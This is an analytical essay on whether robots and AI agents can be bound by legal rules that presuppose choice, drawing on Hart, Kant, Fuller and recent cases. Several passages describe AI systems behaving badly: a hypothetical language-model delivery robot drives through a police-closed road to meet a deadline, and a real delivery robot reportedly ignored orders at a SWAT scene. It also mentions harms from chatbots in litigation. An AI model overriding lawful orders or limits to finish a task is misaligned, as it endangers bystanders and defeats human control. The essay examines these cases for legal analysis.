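# Can Robots Be Subjects of Legal Rules That Presuppose Choice?

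## Legal subjects, legal objects and rules that presuppose choice

Lawyers sort everything they deal with into subjects and objects. A legal subject is an entity to which the law assigns duties, rights or both, such as a human being or a company. A legal object is a thing that legal subjects own, use or are responsible for, and it has no duties or rights of its own. Cars, dogs and robots are all legal objects. Robots here are machines that sense, decide and act without step-by-step human direction, including software agents wherever having a body makes no difference. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) found in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems* that AI systems count as objects everywhere the law has ruled on the matter. When a robot does something the law regulates, courts therefore look for a person or company behind it.

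Many legal rules presuppose choice, meaning that they make sense only if the addressee could either comply or not. Forbidding a falling rock to fall, for example, would be pointless. Unlike a rock, a robot can plan a route, read a sign and change course. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether any such machine could be the addressee of a rule that presupposes choice, and about whether legal status ever required the ability to choose.

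### Subjects and objects

The division between legal subjects and objects goes back to Roman law and the early common law. When an object does harm, lawyers look for a subject who is responsible. A manufacturer is responsible for a defective product, and the owner of an animal may be strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault. If they find no such subject, the event is an "act of god" and whoever suffered the loss bears it. Alexander and colleagues explain that legal actions against goods let a court decide who could have them when the owner was unknown or out of reach. The United States brought such actions against 422 casks of wine in 1828 and a consignment of powders for drunkenness in 1941, though nobody thought that the wine had done wrong.

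Bertolini and Episcopo, in *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects* (2022), argue that there is no third category between legal subject and legal object. An entity that can hold rights is a subject, and one that can hold none, but over which others can hold rights, is an object. A company owns things and people can also buy and sell it, so on their account it is a subject in one relation and an object in the other. The researcher Yueh-Hsuan Weng has proposed a third category, as Anders Sandberg reports in Robohub's *Law-abiding robots* (2016). Weng's "third existence" would be a special status for robots with partial rights and obligations. Some of this disagreement is only about labels, because a robot with partial rights would already be a subject on Bertolini and Episcopo's definition.

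More importantly for robots, an entity can have rights without duties, or duties without rights. A newborn child can inherit a house but has almost no duties. Under the German *Civil Code (Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch)*, a child under seven cannot make a contract and is not liable for damage. Kurki (2023), in *Legal Personhood*, reports that writers most often define legal persons as beings that hold, or at least could hold, rights "and/or" duties. This definition does not distinguish entities that have both from those that have only one. It is clearer to keep "legal person" for a subject with both, and to let "legal subject" cover an entity with only one.

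Whether an infant has rights depends on what a right is. Kurki sets out two theories in *Why Things Can Hold Rights*. According to the interest theory, rights protect interests, so infants have them. On this theory foetuses have them too, which is a problem for anyone who thinks that holding a right makes a being a legal person. According to the will theory, holding a right means having the power to control somebody else's duty. An infant controls nobody's duties, so on this theory it has no rights. The will theory in effect makes choice a condition of having rights. Most jurists nonetheless agree that a newborn is a person, which suggests that in practice they recognise rights without requiring choice. Duties are a harder case because many of them come from rules that presuppose choice.

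### How rules presuppose choice

Criminal law starts from the voluntary act. The American Law Institute published the *Model Penal Code* in 1962 as a template for US states to adopt or adapt. Under section 2.01, a person is guilty of an offence only if he acted voluntarily or failed to do something he was physically able to do. Voluntary acts exclude reflexes, movements during sleep or under hypnosis, and any other movement that is not "a product of the effort or determination of the actor". The commentary to the Hawaii Revised Statutes has nearly the same list. A man whose arm knocks a stranger into traffic during a seizure has therefore committed no offence, however serious the injury.

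The Australian Attorney-General's Department's *Voluntariness*, part of a guide to the federal Criminal Code, defines involuntary conduct by the absence of all capacity for choice. For example, a driver who must stop when a customs officer orders it fails to do so involuntarily if the driver could neither hear the order nor perceive that anyone had given one. According to the guide, sleepwalkers may also act involuntarily when they attack someone in a purposeful and directed way, even with an intention to kill. Purposeful behaviour is therefore not enough to make an act voluntary, which matters for robots because their behaviour looks purposeful.

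Most serious offences also have a mental element, a state of mind that the prosecution must prove. Someone who takes another person's umbrella, believing it to be her own, is not a thief. Section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code* grades these states and defines three of them in terms of consciousness or awareness. A person acts purposely when the forbidden conduct or result is his "conscious object", knowingly when he is aware of what he is doing or practically certain of what it will cause, and recklessly when he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk.

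A person is negligent if he should have been aware of a risk and his failure to notice it was a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would have taken in his situation. Civil courts apply a milder version of this standard to accidents, as when a driver fails to look before turning. Of the tests for fault, reasonable care seems the easiest to apply to a machine, since a court can compare what the machine did with what a careful driver would have done. But the comparison only makes sense if the machine could have taken more care.

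Some rules give people a power to change their own legal position rather than forbidding anything. Making a contract is the standard example. Section 104 of the German code withholds this power from young children and from anyone in a lasting state of mental disturbance "which prevents the free exercise of will". If such a person signs a contract, nobody blames them for signing, but the signature has no effect.

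Duress differs again because the person still makes a choice, as when a bank clerk opens the safe because a robber has a gun to her head. The Australian guide distinguishes her from people who lacked any capacity to choose, because her conduct is voluntary. She escapes conviction only because she has a defence, which requires that her response to the threat was reasonable. In *Legal Responsibility and Excuses*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described the mental conditions of punishment in general as a set of excuses.

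Many rules do not assume that the thing they regulate can choose. Under Florida Statutes' *Personal delivery devices and mobile carriers* (2025), a delivery robot must have brakes that can bring it to a controlled stop. A robot meets that standard as a ladder meets a safety standard, and any choosing happened earlier, in a factory or a purchasing department. Strict liability for animals likewise does not depend on whether the animal could have acted otherwise. As Sandberg notes in the same Robohub article, the common law treats domestic and wild animals differently because the risks from a domestic animal are easier to foresee, while the owner of a wild animal is strictly liable and ought to know that he does not know the animal.

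Jurisdictions draw the line between the two groups of rules differently. Section 2.05 of the *Model Penal Code* does not require a voluntary act or a mental element for "violations", its lowest grade of offence, unless the definition of the offence includes them or a court finds them compatible with effective enforcement. The Australian code does not require proof of fault for strict liability offences, but it still requires voluntary conduct. So the same minor traffic offence could presuppose choice in Australia but not in an American state that followed the *Model Penal Code*.

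### The closed road

Suppose a delivery company runs a robot whose planning software is a language model, a system that is trained on large amounts of text and can follow written instructions. Here the model also steers the robot. A customer wants lunch by noon, and the company tells the robot to arrive by then. On the way, the robot drives through a road that the police have ordered closed. Who broke which rule?

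*A DoorDash Delivery Robot Wandered Into an Active SWAT Scene* (Prada, 2026) describes how a robot called Dot rolled into an area that armed police had secured in Chandler, Arizona, on June 15, 2026. Officers repeatedly ordered it to turn around, but it stayed even when they set off a flashbang. KYMA's *DoorDash delivery robot disrupts SWAT operation* (2026) also reports the order to turn around, and both articles report that a technician from DoorDash, the delivery company that owns Dot, came and took charge of it. Prada's headline describes the robot as refusing to leave, while DoorDash said it had stopped and waited, as its designers intended. Both descriptions fit a robot standing still, but only the first treats it as having made a choice.

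Several state legislatures have answered part of the question, mostly by making a company responsible. The Texas Transportation Code's *Devices Subject to Pedestrian Laws* (2019) requires a delivery robot to follow the rules for pedestrians unless a rule "cannot by its nature apply to the device". The Arizona Legislature's *Operation requirements* contain a similar exception. In Texas, the business running the robot counts as its operator for the purpose of assessing compliance with traffic law. Customers and dispatchers do not become operators just by requesting a delivery or sending the robot out, but an employee who takes control of it outside the scope of his job does. So if the closure binds pedestrians, the company is the one that violated it in Texas.

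California has taken the same route with self-driving cars. Under the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo that took effect in July, a police officer who sees a self-driving car commit an apparent traffic violation may issue a notice to the manufacturer. The officer may leave the notice in the car, but the manufacturer must send it to the department within 72 hours or risk its permit. For emergencies, the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes an electronic order to clear an area. Local officials send the order to the manufacturer, which must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes.

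Florida's wording is stranger. The Florida Statutes give a delivery robot "all the rights and duties applicable to a pedestrian" while it is using a sidewalk or crosswalk, apart from some extra duties to give way. Taken literally, this makes the robot a legal subject. The rest of the section points the other way. A human operator must be controlling or monitoring the robot, whoever owns and operates it must carry at least $100,000 of liability insurance, and the section contains no penalty that a robot could pay. Probably the legislators used the pedestrian as shorthand for a set of rules about movement. (The robot on the closed road would have a further problem in Florida, where it may enter a public highway only to use a crosswalk.)

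A more serious charge, such as knowingly disobeying a police order, is harder to attribute to anyone. The customer knew nothing about the closure, and the company's staff may have learned of it only afterwards. The image of the barrier went from the robot's camera to the language model, and perhaps nowhere else. Yet the robot cannot be the offender under the *Model Penal Code*, which defines a "person" as a human being or, where relevant, a corporation or unincorporated association. Alexander and colleagues report that some scholars already see a "responsibility gap" in harms by AI systems, a mismatch between how responsibility is attributed and how people think it ought to be. A court's ability to examine whether the company took reasonable care in testing and supervising the robot narrows the gap here, but the court would then be judging the company for carelessness, rather than judging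 anyone for defying the police.

It also matters why the robot drove on. If the camera missed the barrier, the robot resembles the driver who could not hear the customs officer. If the model detected the barrier and would have stopped if not for the noon deadline, its behaviour looks much more like a choice.

### Responsible in which sense?

Hart distinguished four senses of "responsible" in an essay that he reprinted in the postscript to *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968). *Hart on Responsibility* recounts the tale he used to introduce them, about a drunken sea captain. The captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers because that was his job (role-responsibility). He insisted that the storms were responsible for the loss of the ship (causal responsibility). The doctors thought him responsible for his actions, meaning that he had the normal powers of understanding and self-control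 (capacity-responsibility). A criminal court found him responsible for his negligent conduct, and a civil court held him responsible for the loss of life and property (both liability-responsibility).

Nobody disputes that the robot on the closed road caused the breach. It also has a role of sorts, since the company gave it a delivery to make, but a role in Hart's sense brings duties with it, so assigning the robot a task cannot settle whether it can have duties. A legislature can place liability where it likes, as the Texas legislature did. The dispute is about whether an entity needs capacity-responsibility before the law can put it under a duty, and whether a machine could ever have it. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, finds two conditions at the core of Hart's argument, a cognitive capacity to grasp the considerations that bear on an action and a volitional capacity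 to direct one's own behaviour. A language model that can explain what a police barrier is for has at least some claim to the cognitive capacity, but it is much harder to tell from outside whether it directs its own behaviour.

People often confuse three questions: whether a robot can have duties, such as a duty to stop at a police line; whether it can have rights, such as a right to keep money it earns; and who pays when somebody gets hurt. The insurance rules in Texas and Florida largely answer the third question without addressing the first two. Bertolini and Episcopo warn against confusing the general question of rights and duties with the question of liability for harm. They also distinguish ontological reasons for calling a robot a subject, which appeal to what the robot is, from functional reasons, which appeal to the good that the classification would do. A legislature could give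 a robot a narrow, company-like status just to set aside assets for certain claims, without anyone having to believe that the robot understood anything. An argument from the robot's nature is harder to limit in this way, because it may also lead to rights that protect the robot's own interests.

Four positions dominate the debate. The most conservative is that only beings who choose can be subjects of law, so robots should remain objects and the rules should continue to apply to the people who build, own and use them. Some philosophers of law hold instead that people attribute responsibility to one another through a social practice rather than discovering it in nature, and that they could attribute it to machines as well. Others argue that a machine able to reason about law can have duties even if it has no rights, and they call such a machine a legal actor. And some say that legal status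 never depended on choice, since companies are legal persons and infants have rights.

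## The view that only beings who choose can be subjects of law

The idea that only beings who choose can have legal duties is much older than robots. In the thirteenth century Thomas Aquinas argued, in *Whether natural contingents are subject to the eternal law?*, that people can make laws only for rational creatures. When a man uses an irrational thing, he reasoned, the act is the man's own, because he moves the thing. A law about ploughs would therefore govern the people who use them. But by announcing a law to rational subjects, a lawgiver can put in their minds "a rule which is a principle of action".

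In *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined* (1832), Austin defined a law as a rule that one intelligent being lays down to guide another over whom he has power. People also speak of the laws that animals, plants and moving bodies observe, but Austin dismissed this as metaphor. He argued that a being too limited to conceive the purpose of a law lacks "the will which law can work on". His test was reason, and he wrote before there were machines that could read a rule.

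### Kant, Fuller and Hart

Kant, in *General Introduction to the Metaphysic of Morals* (1797), distinguished persons from things by whether anyone can impute actions to them. To impute an action to someone is to judge that they were its author or "free cause". Nobody can impute an action to a thing, because a thing is "void of freedom".

Kant understood freedom as the power of reason to move someone to act independently of impulse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Moral Philosophy* explains that a will with this power is the author of the law that binds it. Freedom in this sense is not the ability to obey or break the law. People do break laws, but Kant regarded this as a weakness, so a robot could not prove itself free by disobeying. He thought legal duties require less than moral ones, since a person who pays a debt only from fear of the bailiff has still done what the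 law requires. But even a legal duty requires a subject with some motive the law can appeal to, if only an aversion to penalties.

In *The Morality of Law* (revised edition, 1969), Lon Fuller argued that anyone who governs by rules is committed to seeing the people they govern as responsible agents, who can understand rules, follow them and answer for their failures. Secret laws, retrospective laws and orders to do the impossible therefore affront human dignity. If people were incapable of responsible action, he argued, such laws would no longer be an affront, and even the word "judge" would be out of place: "we no longer judge a man, we act upon him". Bennett, in *Leaving the Hart-Fuller Debate and Reclaiming Fuller*, a review of a book by Kristen Rundle, describes human agency as the key idea in Fuller's thought.

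Robots seem to be among the things people act upon. Engineers can rewrite a delivery robot's software without notice and then give its earlier routes lower scores under the new standard, and nobody thinks the engineers have wronged the robot.

Fuller believed that the idea of a responsible agent mattered well beyond criminal law. Judges also use fault and intent to settle disputes about contracts, accidents and property, and they are at a loss when neither helps. His example was a river that changes course, taking twenty acres from one owner and adding twenty-five to another's land. He thought every legal problem would be like this one without the idea of a responsible agent.

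Hart asked why courts should care whether an accused person was unconscious, mistaken or under threat. One answer is that courts are looking for moral guilt. Hart rejected this because many criminal laws merely protect an economic scheme, such as a state monopoly of rail transport, and the state may justly punish someone who knowingly breaks one even if the act is morally neutral. Jeremy Bentham answered that punishment is wasted on anyone whom the threat of punishment could not have influenced. Hart replied that punishing such a person may still deter others. If the law made no exception for insanity, it might deter people who now hope to escape punishment by faking it.

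Hart's own answer was that criminal law is a "choosing system", in which people can find out roughly what penalty an action carries and then decide whether to act. Excuses serve the same purpose as the rules that invalidate a will signed by mistake or under threats, because both make what happens to people depend on what they chose. Without excuses, he argued, people could not predict when the state would punish them, since an accidental collision with a stranger might lead to prison. Their choices would have less influence on their lives, and they would suffer penalties without having gained any satisfaction from the crime.

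Hart contrasted this system with Erewhon, the country in Samuel Butler's novel, where doctors send people with criminal tendencies away for a cure of no fixed length. He opposed such a programme no matter how much it might improve public safety. Yet a manufacturer that recalls a robot because tests suggest it might enter closed roads does much the same thing, and it would be strange to object to the recall.

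### The argument from choice

Together, these writers support the following argument:

1. A rule that presupposes choice guides its addressee only if the addressee can take it as a reason for acting.
2. Only a being that can choose can take a rule as a reason.
3. Robots are objects that do what their design and inputs make them do, so they do not choose.
4. Therefore, rules that presuppose choice cannot address robots.

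The conceptual version of the view holds that a command to an object is empty, whatever good or harm comes of issuing it. A moral version rests on fairness, and a political version rests on keeping people accountable.

Even if the argument succeeds, it covers only duties under rules that presuppose choice, which is less than its defenders often want. It does not show that robots cannot have rights or other kinds of duties. Newborn children are legal subjects, although they cannot take a rule as a reason either. To exclude robots from that status altogether, a defender would also have to argue that every legal subject must be capable of duties that presuppose choice, which is much harder to defend.

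Premise 1 can be true even though people rarely consult the law before acting. Hart conceded that most people obey without weighing the consequences of disobedience, but he stressed that they could always stop and ask whether to obey. Knowlton clarifies the premise in *HLA Hart's Concept of Law and the Problem with Computerized Officials* with an example from Hart's later work. An observer who knew nothing of traffic law could learn to predict that cars stop at red lights, but he would not know, as every driver does, that the red light is the reason for stopping.

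Premise 2 is more contentious. Knowlton quotes the legal scholar Brian Sheppard, who wrote in 2018 that acknowledging a reason requires some capacity to disregard it, weigh it against other reasons or follow it. Sheppard thought machines lacked this capacity. Knowlton's own argument is that machines cannot criticise themselves, because somebody else has to tell them when they are wrong. This is no longer generally true, since AI agents that write software now routinely run it, find their own mistakes and fix them. A defender could answer that finding a mistake is not the same as holding oneself to a standard.

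Suppose the delivery robot on the closed road detected the barrier and drove on because of the noon deadline. It appears to have weighed one reason against another, though perhaps only in the sense that a pair of scales weighs two parcels. Deciding whether the robot chose requires an account of what choosing is, and defenders of the view do not agree on one.

Kant set the standard for choice so high that he thought no possible experience could supply an example of freedom. Robots presumably fail it, but nobody can show by observation that humans meet it. Hart's standard was much lower. He relied on the everyday facts that lead people to say "He did what he chose", and he thought these facts would remain true even if we discovered that human choices are determined. Humans plainly meet this standard, but a machine might meet it too. A defender of the choice requirement needs a standard that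 humans demonstrably meet and robots demonstrably fail, and neither Kant nor Hart supplies one.

Some theorists of criminal law do not base responsibility on choice. Mousourakis (1998), in *Character, Choice and Criminal Responsibility*, compares the choice theory with a character theory, in which responsibility depends on what an action reveals about the person who did it. A robot with stable dispositions might fit the character theory better than the choice theory, though it would be odd to speak of its character if it had no values of its own.

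### Is the argument circular?

Critics can fairly complain that Premise 3, which calls robots objects, assumes what the argument is supposed to prove. "Object" is a legal classification. Robots are objects because lawmakers and courts treat them as objects, and this does not show that the law could not treat them differently. Bertolini and Episcopo consider legal subjectivity a technical device for simplifying legal dealings and deny that it depends on a machine's intrinsic nature. Lawmakers have changed such classifications before. Brożek and Jakubiec (2017), in *On the legal responsibility of autonomous machines*, mention the slaves and children whom legal systems excluded, and the Whanganui River in New Zealand, which has gained legal standing.

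One of Austin's own examples is awkward for this view. To show that a rule can bind particular individuals, he wrote that a master may set a rule for his slave. In 1832, when his book was published, the law in much of the British Empire still treated slaves as property. So a human being could be an object in law and yet, by Austin's account, receive a rule.

The best reply is to stop relying on the word "object". Kant called something a thing because it lacked freedom, not because of how the law classified it. On this reading, premise 3 is a factual claim about robots, and the history of slavery no longer counts against it. The law was wrong about slaves because they could choose all along, but a defender can say that it is right about robots because they cannot. The river is no counterexample either, since nobody expects it to obey a rule. This answers the charge of circularity, but the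 defender now has to show that robots cannot choose, and has to keep showing it as robots change.

The claim that robots do what their design and inputs make them do fits a machine that follows a coded route. It is less clear what the claim rules out when a company types an instruction to keep off closed roads and a language model applies it to a barrier that nobody foresaw. Guiding a robot this way is similar to how Aquinas describes a lawgiver guiding a rational subject. Before language models could steer robots, Ryan Calo observed that robots accomplish tasks in ways nobody can anticipate and that they blur the line between person and instrument.

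However, a roulette wheel is unpredictable and does not choose, so unpredictability alone does not show that a robot chooses. Defenders of this view can also say that typing an instruction is another way of setting a machine, like fitting a speed limiter. If the company can make the robot comply, a separate duty for the robot adds nothing to the company's own duty. This reply is strong as long as the company can control how the robot responds to its instructions.

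### Fairness to the addressee

According to the moral version, it is unfair to hold people responsible if they had no fair chance to comply. This principle is hard to dispute when applied to human beings. Hart thought it should protect people even when allowing excuses makes the law's threats less effective.

It is not obvious whom the principle protects when it is applied to a robot. The losses Hart described fall on someone who makes plans and cares how they turn out. If a robot has no such interests, a court that ordered its destruction for something it could not avoid would be unfair to nobody, so the moral version of the principle gives no reason against the order. If the robot does have such interests, the principle protects it, but then it looks much less like an object.

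A defender can accept the first half of this dilemma and reply, quoting Fuller, that if there is nobody to treat unfairly, there is nobody to hold responsible, and "punishing" the robot is only a misleading name for acting upon it. But having nothing to lose is different from being unable to follow a rule. Hart admitted that excuses may be worthless to a man so poor that he must steal or starve, yet he did not conclude that the man was not subject to law. To show that a robot with nothing to lose cannot be a subject of law, the defender has to go back to the conceptual version.

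Fairness can also count against addressing legal rules only to humans. Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody can hold an autonomous weapon responsible, because nobody can punish it. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher 2017) quotes his conclusion that the officer who ordered its use would then sometimes be held responsible for actions he had no control over. Sparrow was writing about war, where the law requires human addressees, but a delivery company could make the same complaint.

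The complaint is not very persuasive when it concerns compensation. Fuller noted that when neither side is clearly at fault, judges ask who had the best chance to prevent the harm, and with a delivery robot that will usually be the company. Punishment is more difficult, because Hart observed that crimes that require no proof of fault are mostly petty, such as selling adulterated milk, and usually carry a fine, and that critics object even to these. On the conservative view, then, somebody can be made to pay for almost any accident, but sometimes nobody deserves blame.

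### The humans behind the robot

The political version of this view is that treating robots as subjects of law may undermine people's accountability. In September 2010 two British research councils, including EPSRC, which funds engineering research, held a retreat where experts in technology, law and the arts drew up five rules. EPSRC's *Principles of robotics* begins with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which require robots to protect and obey humans. The group thought these laws inappropriate because they treat robots as people, when the humans who design and use robots "must be the actual subjects of any law".

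The group's second rule states that humans, not robots, are responsible agents. The fifth requires that it should be possible to find out who is responsible for any robot, and the commentary adds that "a robot is never legally responsible for anything". The group suggested a public register like the one Britain then kept of who was responsible for each car. It preferred this to the arrangement for dogs, whose owners did not have to register. An injured person would then know whom to approach first, even if the designer and the user eventually shared the liability. Another rule forbids using the illusion of emotions and intent to exploit vulnerable users.

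The group presented these recommendations as a "living document" to inform debate. They do not prove that robots cannot choose, and they do not need to, because someone who believed that robots could choose might still want a human to answer for each of them, just as an employer can be liable for what an employee freely does. This makes the political version the easiest of the three to defend. But "never" is a strong claim, and it is as much a prediction about policy as a description of machines.

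Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, reach a similar position from a practical worry. If liability depends on intention, and AI agents have no intentions of the human kind, a company might escape liability by letting software do the work. They propose objective standards, which measure conduct against a benchmark such as reasonable care, regardless of anyone's intentions. They write that the programs "are not the responsible actors". They limited their claim about intentions to the AI agents that existed in 2024.

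In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) draw on newer experiments in which autonomous agents persisted in their goals and developed their own strategies. They propose factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's actions as intentional for the purposes of a particular legal rule. They treat legal status as a separate question, and argue that their approach achieves what supporters of AI personhood want without making the system a person. A court could find that the delivery robot deliberately passed the barrier and then hold the company responsible. Recognising a machine's agency would help its owner escape responsibility only if the machine also bore the liability.

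### What ordinary people would accept

Brożek and Jakubiec defend the conservative conclusion without relying on premise 3. They do not think that lacking free will rules out machine responsibility, since people attribute free will and intentions to one another in everyday life without testing for them. But they also deny that lawmakers can make anything they like a legal agent. They argue that a legislature could pass such a law, but it would remain "law in books" and never become "law in action", the rules that courts enforce.

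Brożek and Jakubiec's reason is that people have to be able to understand the law, and people understand behaviour in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. They imagine a political party that wins an election and removes all such words from the criminal code. Where the old code described an offender as someone who acted with intention, the new one describes someone with raised blood pressure in certain parts of the brain. Even if the science were perfect, nobody could follow the new code.

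Next, Brożek and Jakubiec imagine Mr Y, who is likeable, helpful and dignified when his hot-headed employer mistreats him. One day his friends learn that he is an android running very good algorithms. Brożek and Jakubiec believe that most people would then stop feeling sympathy or gratitude towards him, and would find him no more blameworthy than a falling stone.

The law holds companies responsible although they have no minds. Brożek and Jakubiec argue that this is not a counterexample to the view, because there are always human beings behind a company. German law does not allow criminal proceedings against companies, and French and Polish law allow them only when someone has identified the individual who committed the act on the company's behalf. An autonomous machine, by contrast, would have to count as an actor in its own right.

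The example of Mr Y is less convincing than it looks. Sympathy and gratitude depend on whether he can suffer or make a sacrifice, while blame depends on whether he can act for reasons, so someone could stop feeling sympathy or gratitude towards him and still blame him. Brożek and Jakubiec also did not survey anyone about him. They acknowledge a 1944 experiment in which people saw intentions in moving geometric shapes, but they doubt that anyone would continue to see them that way for long. They also cite research from 2006 which found that as children grow older, they see robots as less alive, but the robots in that research could not hold a conversation or explain why they had stopped at a barrier.

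They also describe evidence that ordinary ideas of agency vary. In a 1994 study of newspaper reports on mass murders, Chinese reporters stressed circumstances, such as a gunman's recent dismissal from his job, while American reporters stressed the killers' character. Both groups condemned the killings, so people can agree in blaming someone while explaining his actions differently. This suggests that ordinary ideas of agency are less fixed than the argument requires.

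Brożek and Jakubiec accept that ideas about who counts as an agent can change. People once treated animals, rivers and volcanoes as actors, and may one day treat robots as full moral and legal agents, though in 2017 that seemed far off. Their objection, unlike Kant's, would then disappear even if the machines had not changed.

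## How courts and legislatures have treated machine choice so far

Courts and legislatures have so far made humans answer for what machines do, as the conservative view recommends, but they have rarely justified this by finding that machines cannot choose. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman 2026) found only one government that had even claimed to give a robot legal personhood. Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had granted citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid robot, but it never released a document confirming this, and the announcement was probably a publicity stunt.

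### The mind behind a trading program

Contract law sometimes releases a party who made a fundamental mistake, but only if the other party knew or ought to have known about it. Judges therefore have to examine the other party's state of mind, which is difficult when two computer programs made the contract overnight. The Singapore Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

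Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with its own software. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed most of the orders on the exchange. With few orders left, the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether, a cryptocurrency, could no longer cover their loans. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's offer of about 10 bitcoin per ether, roughly 250 times the market rate. Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2, had programmed that price as a fallback for times when the exchange had too few orders to base a price on. Quoine noticed the trades the next day and cancelled them, and B2C2 sued.

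Quoine argued that the customers had bought by mistake and that B2C2 knew it. But nobody at B2C2 was aware of the trades until they were over. Most of the judges examined what the programmer, Boonen, knew from the time he wrote the program until the contract was made. They asked whether he knew or should have known that only someone making a mistake would accept his price, and whether he meant to exploit such a mistake. The trial judge had found that Boonen chose the price to protect his system in unusual conditions and did not believe that only a mistaken trader would pay it, so the trades stood.

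Low and Mik had criticized the trial judgment, arguing that a programmer cannot realistically know of a future mistake. The majority replied that he need only foresee the type of mistake. They also considered knowledge gained after programming, to cover anyone who discovers a flaw later and leaves the software running to profit from it.

The judges looked past the software because it was deterministic, meaning that it always gave the same output for the same input and could not develop its own responses. At the trial, in the Singapore International Commercial Court (2019), the judge had compared such programs to a kitchen blender and found that they have "no mind of their own". This comes close to a finding that a machine cannot choose, but he limited it to the programs in front of him. He expected the law to develop, particularly for artificial intelligence that could be said to have a mind.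 He also quoted Lord Briggs of the UK Supreme Court, who thought that judges used to identifying the governing mind of a company would be able to do the same for robots. (Lord Briggs may have meant the human in charge of the robot, since a company's governing mind is normally a human being.) When Quoine asked the trial judge to treat the programs as legal agents of the companies using them, he declined to give a view on the legal relationship between them.

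The court's description of a deterministic program combines two properties, and a language model can have one without the other. An operator can set up a model to give the same answer to the same input every time, even though no programmer chose that answer. Asking what the programmer knew makes sense when he decided what the software would do, as Boonen decided on 10 bitcoin. It is much less useful for the delivery robot that passes a police barrier to meet a noon deadline, because the engineers may never have thought about barriers and the dispatcher was thinking about the delivery. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* raises the same difficulty for contracts, where *Quoine* leaves open whose mental state matters when a company contracts through AI that is not deterministic.

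Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have let Quoine undo the trades. He asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. B2C2's own staff had answered that question the next morning, when they emailed Quoine about a "major" database breakdown. Mance described computers as "outworkers, not overlords" and assumed they are not conscious of the circumstances in which they trade. His test would work equally well for a language model, because it does not depend on what the machine was doing or what its programmer foresaw.

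### A chatbot's advice

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, rejected the idea that a chatbot is responsible for what it says. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. According to Sookman (2024), the tribunal found that the passenger had reasonably relied on this advice and would not have flown at the last minute had he known he would have to pay the full fare.

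Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Foster & Company's *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149 (CanLII)* quotes the tribunal's answer that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website". The airline lost because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal thus held the company to a rule that presupposes choice.

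The tribunal did not need to decide what the chatbot could do. As the law firm Lenczner Slaght (2024) observed, nobody appears to have given evidence about the chatbot's nature or who designed it. The phrase "separate legal entity" was the tribunal's own reading of the defence. Air Canada's argument also covered its human representatives, so if it had worked, the airline could have avoided liability for a clerk who gave the same bad advice. Air Canada would have been liable for the clerk's advice even though a clerk can choose, so it would have lost even if the tribunal had believed that the chatbot chose its words.

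### Authors and speakers

*Thaler v. Perlmutter* addressed whether a machine could be an author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register the copyright in a picture and named his program, the Creativity Machine, as its only author. The US Copyright Office refused. In March 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. agreed with the Office that "author" in the Copyright Act means a human being.

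The Copyright Act does not define "author," so the judges worked out its meaning from other provisions. An author owns the copyright from the beginning, but a machine cannot own property. Copyright usually lasts for the author's lifetime plus seventy years, and some of an author's rights pass to a surviving spouse and children. Anyone transferring a copyright must sign the transfer. Most of these provisions have nothing to do with choice, so a machine that deliberated over every line of a picture would still have no lifespan in the relevant sense and no surviving spouse.

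One provision does presuppose choice, because it requires joint authors to intend to merge their contributions into a single work. The judges remarked that machines have no minds and intend nothing. That remark is about machines as well as the statute, but it was one consideration among several, and the judges would have reached the same result without it. They also acknowledged that fiction contains far more capable machines, such as the android Data in *Star Trek*, and left it to Congress and the Copyright Office to decide how to treat any such machines. In March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal, which left the decision in place without endorsing its reasoning.

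Companies can be authors under the same Act when their employees create something at work, so an author under the statute is not always a human being. The judges answered that a human still has to make the work before the law can credit it to the company. Human authorship is thus a condition that Congress wrote into copyright law and could remove.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company after her fourteen-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, died by suicide. The company defended the chatbot's words as protected speech instead of disowning them, arguing that the First Amendment barred her claims. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case go ahead. She was not prepared, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech.

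Conway reasoned that the earlier cases protect speech because somebody makes an expressive choice, such as what to print or which posts to remove from a website. The company had not explained why words strung together by a language model express anything in this sense. She drew on a 2024 case about social media, in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett had asked whether any human being with free-speech rights makes an expressive choice if a platform's owners let a language model decide which posts are hateful.

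Conway did not decide whether the model had made a choice of its own. Such a finding probably would not have helped the company, which would then have been defending somebody else's speech. She accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but that right applies only if the output is speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed her reasoning.

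### State laws against AI personhood

State legislators have addressed the status of machines more directly. Idaho passed the first US law against AI personhood in 2022, Utah passed another in 2024, and Tennessee followed in 2026. None of the three laws mentions choice, intention or the ability to follow rules.

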